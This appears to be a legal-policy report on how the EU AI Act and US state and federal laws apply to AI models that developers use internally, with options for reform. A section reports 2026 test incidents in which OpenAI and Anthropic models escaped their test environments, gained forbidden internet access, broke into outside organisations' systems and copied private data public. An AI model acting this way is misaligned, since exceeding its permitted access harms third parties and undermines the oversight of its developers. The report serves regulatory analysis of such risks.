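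The EU has some ways to learn about internal models. Article 52 requires early notification, and if the Commission discovers a model that nobody notified, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so the AI Office could ask each one about its internal models.

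However, a company that believed its model was outside the Act would not submit a notification for it, and could refuse to answer questions for the same reason. A notification also would not identify the agents staff had built on a model or what those agents could access.

### The AI Office's powers over models

The Commission gained powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls along with its power to impose fines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 91 lets it request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means,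 and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

These powers do not depend on the model having customers, so an evaluator could test the stronger model in the same way as one on sale. The evaluator might also need access to the agent, since a model with tools and permissions can do things that the model alone cannot. The company might refuse, arguing that Article 92 covers only the model. The reference to other technical means supports the AI Office's case for access but does not clearly settle the question.

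Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with certain duties, or mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider does not comply with such a request, breaches its duties, refuses access or gives misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

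### Withdrawal and recall without customers

A manufacturer withdraws a saw by stopping shops from selling it, and recalls it by getting it back from buyers. Neither measure makes much sense for a model that never left the company. The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its supply to the market, which would have no effect on the research agent.

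The definition of recall is more useful because it includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use. It covers systems that a provider has made available to deployers, so the company could object that it had made the agent available only to itself. But if the Act treats the company as both provider and deployer, there is no obvious reason why holding both roles should let it avoid a recall.

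A recall could, by analogy, require the company to remove the stronger model from the agent or close the Dublin accounts. Either step would undo how, on the Commission's reading, the company placed the model on the market. An order to delete the model or stop using it in California would be much harder to justify. The Commission's power over the model comes from the model's presence on the EU market, and closing the accounts would end that presence even if the California staff kept using it.

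A request to mitigate risk would therefore probably achieve more than a recall. The Commission could ask the company to limit the agent's access to the internet, require human approval before each training run, or improve the monitoring. Since both offices use the same agent, the company might find it easier to make these changes everywhere than to maintain a separate version for Dublin. But the company could instead close the Dublin accounts, and the Commission would then have to show that it still had power over the model.

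### Inspecting the agent

The July amendments also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems. Under the new Article 75, it alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the company's use of them as a deployer. It would supervise the research agent, and also the hiring tool if the company had built that on its own general-purpose model. If the hiring tool used a narrow model that only ranked applications, an Irish authority would normally supervise it.

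Article 75a lets AI Office officials inspect a company remotely or enter its premises in the EU. They can examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms, and the police can help if the company resists. The AI Office can also order the company to give access to its systems, explain them and preserve records. Officials could ask engineers in Dublin to show them what the agent was allowed to do and what it had done, but they could not enter the headquarters in California.

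The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office also has the corrective powers in Article 16(3) of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include having a product destroyed or made inoperable. Unlike withdrawal, these two measures could affect something that stays with its maker.

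But the AI Office could use these powers to enforce only a few duties concerning the agent. Officials could enter the Dublin office to check whether the agent's reports carried a machine-readable mark, but they could not use the rules for systems to make the company assess whether the agent might escape human control. They could require that assessment under the rules for models, although Articles 91 to 93 do not let them enter the building.

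The AI Office may be able to combine the two. Article 75a(8) limits the use of information from these inspections to the purposes of the AI Act, but not to the rules for systems. If officials found evidence in Dublin that the company had ignored a serious risk from the stronger model, they could therefore argue that they may use that evidence to enforce Article 55. The company would have a good objection if the officials had inspected the agent only as a pretext for investigating the model. The AI Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge must check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive.

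## How is the AI Act being applied to the agent incidents of 2026?

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had used the AI Act only to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Commission's case is strongest where the company was already selling the model involved and weakest where the company had kept the model in-house.

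### Which models were on the market

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach later that month. Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

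Each of Anthropic's three incidents involved a different model, though press reports often attribute all three to one. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows whether each company had released the models at the time.

| Model | During the incident | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Unreleased | Never intended for release |
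| GPT-5.6 Sol | Just released | On sale |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Unreleased | Released |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably unreleased | Released in April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Probably unreleased | Sold to selected customers from June 2026 |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Unreleased | Still internal in September 2026 |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's internal model was the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. Selected partners could use Sol from 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July, after a delay that Quartz (2026) attributes to the US government. Unless OpenAI held back the launch in the EU, Sol had therefore been on the EU market for at least a day when the break-in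 began on 10 July.

Anthropic says all four of its incidents happened in evaluations it regularly runs before release. The order of incident and release is least certain for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July happened in April, and it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

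Mythos 5 went on sale on 9 June, but only to customers who already had access to its predecessor, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). A restricted release still places a model on the market if it has even one paying customer in the EU.

### From voluntary documents to requests for information

In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were then working on AI safety. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

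The intrusions the two companies disclosed all happened before 2 August. Tech Policy Press notes that providers' duties had already applied for a year, although the Commission could not yet investigate or impose fines. A company could therefore object to a fine for something it did in July. The Commission could reply that the duties were already binding, or examine whether the company's risk assessments were still inadequate after 2 August.

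OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a 14 October Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The exact date of the requests is unclear. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places them in October. But *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests had already gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission must therefore have sent them between 2 August and 9 October.

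Virkkunen made these remarks to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss of control over models, how well developers can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. According to Euronews, the experts were concerned that many incidents might go unreported.

The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On security, the AI Office asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. A company faces that risk whether or not it ever sells the model, so the Commission is already using the Act to ask about internal practices, although this does not prove that the Act regulates them.

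In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to ensure compliance. She did not name any companies or explain how the Act would apply to a test.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

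### The case that testing is outside the Act

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks the legislators did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

Scannell's position on the escape is well supported. The escape was not supply for an intended purpose, since neither company meant its agents to attack strangers. Losing control of the agents did not place them on the market either, because the victims received no product.

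The testing argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the testing exclusion ends at release and Sol was probably already on sale. OpenAI could object that it was testing Sol with weaker safeguards than customers received, so the tested version was not the one on sale. But the Commission's broad view of what counts as one model suggests that both versions are the same model.

The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic believed that its tests were sealed off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. The Commission could argue that these were real-world tests, whatever Anthropic believed. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a way of checking whether AI systems meet the Act's requirements, which is not what Anthropic was doing. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would still have to show that Anthropic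 had placed the model on the market or put a system into service.

The facts are clearer in a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But the incident is a poor basis for a case against Anthropic because a British public body ran the test.

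### The Commission's argument from the escape

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

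The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it is not a legal basis for acting. Unlike the EU directive on genetically modified micro-organisms, the AI Act does not regulate the laboratory work itself, and harm to a company that operates in the EU is not a form of supply. The provision on output used in the EU does not apply either, because Hugging Face was not using the agents' output.

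Effects on the EU market still help determine whether a risk is systemic. Euronews reports that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The effect on those customers could help the Commission show that a provider had neglected a systemic risk, but it could not make OpenAI the provider of a model it had never placed on the market.

The official's position would also limit the Commission. If the Commission enforced the Act only after an escape, a company could run a dangerous test in a badly sealed environment and face scrutiny only if something went wrong.

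### A failure of risk assessment

Unnamed people familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg another argument, also relayed by Stanciuc, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has no named proponent comparable to Scannell, but it is stronger than the argument from the escape because it relies on duties that a company already has as the provider of a model it sells.

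It works best for Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI's account contains evidence that the company missed warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs.

The argument can also apply to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, even if the exclusion covered the tests when Anthropic ran them. Anthropic became the models' provider by releasing them, and it should have evaluated their risks beforehand. It found the incidents only on 24 July, after both models had gone on sale, so it cannot have considered them in that evaluation. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment (harmful behaviour that its developers did not intend) of this severity. The Commission could therefore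 challenge Anthropic's pre-release risk assessments without claiming power over the tests.

If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applied to Anthropic, it passed on 29 July, the day before the company told the public. The AI Office will know whether it received a report in time.

The companies have a reasonable defence on the merits. An accident does not prove that they neglected their duty to assess risks. Both were trying to measure dangerous abilities when their models got out, and the Act itself requires adversarial testing, which a severe penalty might discourage. But a company that relies on its tests to comply with the Act will have trouble arguing that how it runs them is outside the AI Office's remit.

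The two internal research models are much harder to bring within the Act. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to Sol. If that model and Sol came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission could treat them as versions of one model, which OpenAI had already placed on the market. But similar size does not establish a common origin, and the AI Office would need the training records to find out.

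The Commission could also rely on the wording of Article 55, which requires providers to address risks from the development of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Because "models" is plural, a literal reading could oblige a company that sells one such model to assess the risks of developing others. OpenAI and Anthropic would reply that Article 2(8) excludes the development of any model that has not yet reached the market, and that a general duty in Article 55 cannot override an express limit on the Act's scope. A court would probably agree with them, unless it found that the companies were already using the models in their operations.

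### What a decision would settle

If the Commission found a breach involving only Sol, Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, and the courts upheld the finding, developers would know that their duties for a model on sale extend to how they use it in-house. That would matter for internal versions of commercial models, but it would not settle which duties, if any, apply to a model that a company had never sold in any form, such as the one inside the example developer's research agent.

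A decision against OpenAI over its internal research model could have much wider effects. If the Commission relied on the plural "models" in Article 55, any company that sold one model with systemic risk in the EU would also have to assess the risks of developing its secret models. If the example developer's older model had systemic risk, the company could no longer avoid this duty by closing its Dublin accounts. Under this reading, a developer that sold no such model in the EU would remain outside the Act. A decision based on the escape would also cover that developer, but only after an accident.

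If the companies won because the Act excludes testing, developers could test unreleased models without supervision under it, even when the tests went badly wrong. But the judgment would not exempt internal deployment. Scannell's argument concerns agents that escape "during development", whereas the example developer's staff use their agent every day to produce work that the company keeps. A court could accept this argument and still hold that the company had put its agent into service in Dublin.

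The incidents are a poor test of how the Act applies to internal deployment, because nobody relied on the agents' results for ordinary work. The Commission can argue its case without explaining what "own use" means or whether an internal model can count as placed on the market under recital 97. The court might have to decide when testing ends, which would help clarify how the Act applies to models that staff start using before training is complete.

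OpenAI's internal use of its model could also become part of the case. OpenAI says it restricted the internal model from "research access" after the incident, which implies that some researchers had been able to use it. If they had used it for their everyday work from an office in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had put a system containing the model into service there, but it would then have to defend its reading of recital 97.

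The Commission may never have to defend these arguments in court. It could accept the companies' replies, or ask for safeguards they are willing to adopt. OpenAI has already deactivated its internal model, and Anthropic has introduced stricter rules for outside testers. The Court of Justice would normally rule on the Act's scope in these cases only if one of the companies challenged a Commission decision against it.

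## How could the law be changed to cover internal use?

EU legislators could cover internal AI most fully by placing duties on the company that develops a model, as California and New York have done, whether or not anyone in the EU receives or uses it. This would be the hardest change to enforce and to justify under the EU treaties. Three smaller changes would keep the AI Act's existing structure: new Commission guidelines, an amendment on general-purpose models, and a lighter set of rules for models that stay in-house.

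### New guidelines on own use

The Commission could adopt guidelines without a vote in the Parliament or the Council. To cover the research agent, it could write that *a provider supplies an AI system for own use when it gives staff in the Union access to the system for work whose results the provider keeps, even if training continues*. To cover the model inside the agent, it could add that *a model with systemic risk is placed on the market when its provider builds it into such a system, whatever the staff use it for*. This addition would remove the doubt that the ninth example in the 2025 guidelines created.

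Whether the organisation keeps the results is only one possible test. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the organisation relies on the system's work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These tests are aimed at the right systems, but an authority would have to rely on the company's own description of those systems. As an alternative, they discuss having duties begin once a model has used a set amount of computation in operation. An authority could check that more easily, but a model that summarised millions of harmless documents might exceed the limit, while a dangerous model that ran for an afternoon might not.

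The main weakness of guidelines is that they cannot add a trigger to the Act. If the Court of Justice held that recital 97 is not enough to cover internal models, new guidelines would lose their legal basis along with the old ones. They also could not cover an agent that only the California staff used.

### Putting general-purpose models into service

An amendment would move the rule from the preamble into the articles. Article 2(1)(a) would cover providers *placing on the market or putting into service AI systems or general-purpose AI models*, and the definition of provider in Article 3(3) would need a matching change.

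Legislators could cover internal use with a separate definition, such as *the first use of a general-purpose AI model in the Union, including use by its provider*. This would work better than adding the word "model" to the definition of putting into service, because Article 3(11) requires supply for an intended purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Like the Product Liability Directive, the new definition would refer to use rather than supply, which avoids the question of how a company can supply something to itself. Legislators would also have to end the research exception in Article 3(63) at first use, or the company could still argue that its model was not yet a general-purpose model.

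The amendment would cover the stronger model once the Dublin staff used it, whether or not it was built into an AI system. It would also cover a small firm that used its own modest model to summarise meetings, unless legislators copied recital 97's exception for internal processes into an article or limited the amendment to models with systemic risk.

The amendment's main weakness is that the company could still avoid it by closing the Dublin accounts. It would also do little about accidents in testing, such as those of 2026, if the developer never went on to use or release the model.

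### A lighter regime for models that stay in-house

The hospital device rule first treats a device as put into service, then exempts the hospital from most duties if it meets certain conditions. A version for AI could begin: *A general-purpose model with systemic risk that its developer uses in the Union only within its own organisation shall be considered to have been placed on the market.* A second paragraph would remove the duties that make sense only if the developer has customers, such as providing information to companies that build on the model.

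In return, the developer would have to tell the AI Office that the model exists, record who can use it and what it can access, assess its risks before staff rely on it, and report serious incidents. The developer would lose the exemption if it gave the model to another company. This would suit the research agent better than the full set of duties.

The regime could place lighter duties on a company's most capable model than on the weaker one it sells, which would give the company a reason to keep the stronger model in-house. Legislators could avoid this by keeping the Article 55 duties to assess and reduce systemic risks in full. The developer would then be exempt only from public disclosure and customer paperwork, and the regime would differ little from the amendment on models.

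### Duties on the developer

The fourth route would drop the placing-on-the-market trigger. A new article could provide that *a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the threshold shall assess and report the risks of developing, storing and using it*. The article could apply to developers that are established in the EU or sell any general-purpose model there, so that each has a connection to the EU.

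The example developer sells its older model in the EU, so it would have to report on the stronger one even if nobody in Dublin had access to it. The table compares the four routes in three situations, assuming that legislators limit the second and third routes to use in the EU.

| Situation | Guidelines | Amendment on models | Lighter regime | Duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin staff use the stronger model in the agent | Yes, if the courts accept the Commission's reading | Yes | Yes, with fewer duties | Yes |
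| Only California staff use it | No | No | No | Yes |
| The company stores it and nobody uses it | No | No | No | Yes |

The main weakness of this route is enforcement. EU officials could demand reports about an agent in California but could not enter the building to check them. A developer that sold nothing in the EU and had no office there would also remain outside the rule.

### California's SB 53

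California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The main duties on internal use apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

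SB 53 partly keeps the release trigger. The public report on a new model is due only when the developer "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Under separate provisions on internal use, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the developer must also explain in the framework why it considers its protections adequate.

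Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

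Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define that phrase. Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the company has connected it to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. They consider the missing definition a critical gap in the law's scope.

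The word "extensively" appears only in the provision on reviewing assessments before a decision. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries refer simply to "internal use". A company could therefore delay its review by calling the first months of use a trial, but it could not use the same argument to stop sending summaries.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including its thresholds and its undefined phrase about extensive use.

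New York is stricter on several points. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is the same as in California.

The biggest difference between New York's law and California's is registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, so officials know whom to question, which they would not learn under California's law. But the statement does not have to list the company's models, so officials would still have to ask whether the company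 had an internal research agent.

New York's law also has a territorial gap like the EU's, because it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the example developer sold its older model in New York but kept the stronger one in California, it would have a good argument that it owed New York no summaries about that model.

New York is still building the office that will apply the law. The state announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general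 can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, far below the AI Act's maximum for a large company.

### The first year of filings in California

On the default schedule, large developers should have sent California three rounds of summaries by December 2026. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they are informative or whether officials have acted on them. The state must publish annual reports from January 2027, but these only have to cover incidents.

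The public evidence about incident reporting is discouraging. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

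Amendments to California's SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now says the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill. SB 53 covers internal use in principle, but its definition of an incident left out a serious break-in by an internal model. A European version would need a lower threshold, such as the one for serious cybersecurity breaches in the Code of Practice.

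OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not an agent that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests, because no third party would be involved.

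Whether companies keep their published commitments is also in dispute. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That complaint concerns released models. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), so the state can investigate even when the developer had no duty to report.

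### The federal bill and the developer's custody

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme in the US Department of Energy and prohibit companies from deploying an advanced system unless they take part. Kwon and Casper report that the bill defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Under that definition, the example developer has not deployed its agent, however many of its staff use it.

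The bill would require developers to provide code, training data and model weights on request, even if they had not deployed anything. This duty covers those who develop advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and Kwon and Casper think that internal research could arguably qualify. But the bill's main means of pressure is a ban on deployment, which would have no effect on a company that never intended to release its system.

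Under the federal bill, officials could examine the model itself, but only if they already knew about it. Under the state laws, officials regularly receive information about internal risks, but only in summaries. An EU law could combine these approaches by requiring developers to report the existence of each internal model above a threshold and then letting the AI Office test it.

### The burden on research

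The main objection to any of these changes is that they would slow research. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The same article includes the criticism that a law requiring such safeguards could protect OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI can absorb the costs more easily than its competitors.

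The two state laws partly address this objection by applying their main duties only to companies with large revenues and very large models. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Assessing risks and writing a summary should be much less burdensome than isolating every training run. Kwon and Casper add that developers already take security and safety measures for comparable systems they sell, so they may be able to extend those measures to internal systems instead of inventing new ones. That argument is weaker for an agent whose usefulness depends on permissions no customer would receive.

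Competition is another argument for a common rule. Kwon and Casper describe how a company that spends time securing an internal model can fall behind one that does not. This disadvantage would be smaller if all large developers had the same duty.

Another objection is that regular reporting achieves too little to justify even a small burden. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly summaries could become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* instead describes the summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. Brookings' argument is stronger in the case of internal AI, because an agent can change a great deal between releases. But the summaries create a feedback loop only if officials read them, ask questions and can require changes.

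### Development outside the EU

Stricter rules on use in the EU would give developers another reason to keep their best models away from EU staff. The EU could then lose research jobs without the models becoming any safer.

Duties on the developer would largely remove that incentive, because the company would owe the same reports wherever its staff worked. The EU could also use access to its market as a sanction. One of Kwon and Casper's options is to restrict a company's releases until it shows that its internal systems comply. Under such a rule, the Commission could stop a Californian laboratory from selling its next model in Paris.

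A company that moved its research to the United States would not necessarily escape regulation either. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But European officials have no right to see what companies tell those states. New York's office may pass summaries to "other governmental entities", but it is not specified whether these include foreign ones. Even sharing between states is only a proposal. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators.

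### Checking what companies report

Neither state law requires developers to submit the test results behind their summaries, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for officials to verify the summaries. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone is not enough. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues view SB 53 more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But they still say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

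Other industries show that closer checks are possible. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. For AI, they suggest that companies could keep auditable logs of changes to a system, which regulators could inspect periodically. Regulators would need technical expertise, and they would also need secure facilities because the logs could reveal trade secrets.

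Employees may be the best source of information about a system that no outsider can see. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Employees can rely on that protection more confidently if the Act clearly covers AI systems used only internally.

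The EU is better placed than the US states to verify reports, since the AI Office already has powers of access and inspection. With a new reporting duty, the Office would know where to use those powers.

### The internal market power

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the main legal basis of the AI Act, lets the EU harmonise national laws for the establishment and functioning of the internal market. A developer could object that an agent used only by the company that built it has nothing to do with trade between member states. In its *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive because Article 114's predecessor did not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. The Court required a measure to remove real obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition.

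The objection is weak against a modest extension of an existing product law. In *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), the Court held that a law based on this power, now in Article 114, need not have an actual link with free movement in every situation it covers. The Machinery Regulation rests on Article 114, even though it applies to a saw that its maker uses but never sells. Amending the AI Act to cover developers' own use of their models would likewise apply an Article 114 law to products that their makers use without selling.

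Duties on the developer would be harder to defend, especially for a company that sold nothing. The EU could argue that different national rules on internal AI would distort competition by drawing research teams to the most lenient country. But the Court accepts EU action to prevent future obstacles only if they are likely to arise, so the Commission would need evidence that member states were likely to pass such rules. Limiting the duties to companies that sell models in the EU would strengthen the case, because internal agents help build the products those companies sell.

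If Article 114 were not enough, legislators would need another legal basis in the treaties. The directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, for example, rests on the EU's environmental powers, but those powers cover the escape of a microbe more clearly than the escape of an AI agent. Article 352 allows action where the treaties provide no specific power, but it requires unanimity among the member states.

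### The Digital Omnibus and the revision of the framework

Legislators could have changed the trigger in the Digital Omnibus on AI but did not. Now that the Omnibus is law, a change would require a new Commission proposal. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled a general review for August 2029, though the Commission could propose a change earlier.

The Commission also announced a revision of the New Legislative Framework in its May 2025 single market strategy. Its stated aims included digital product information and support for the circular economy, but not coverage of products made for own use. Even if the revision added a new definition, legislators would still have to amend the AI Act or make the framework's definitions directly binding.

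Nobody appears to have made a prominent proposal to change the trigger through either law. Kwon and Casper set out options without recommending one, and Pistillo focuses on interpreting the current Act. The Commission's promised guidance on the research exclusions may therefore be the first chance to clarify when a developer's own use begins.
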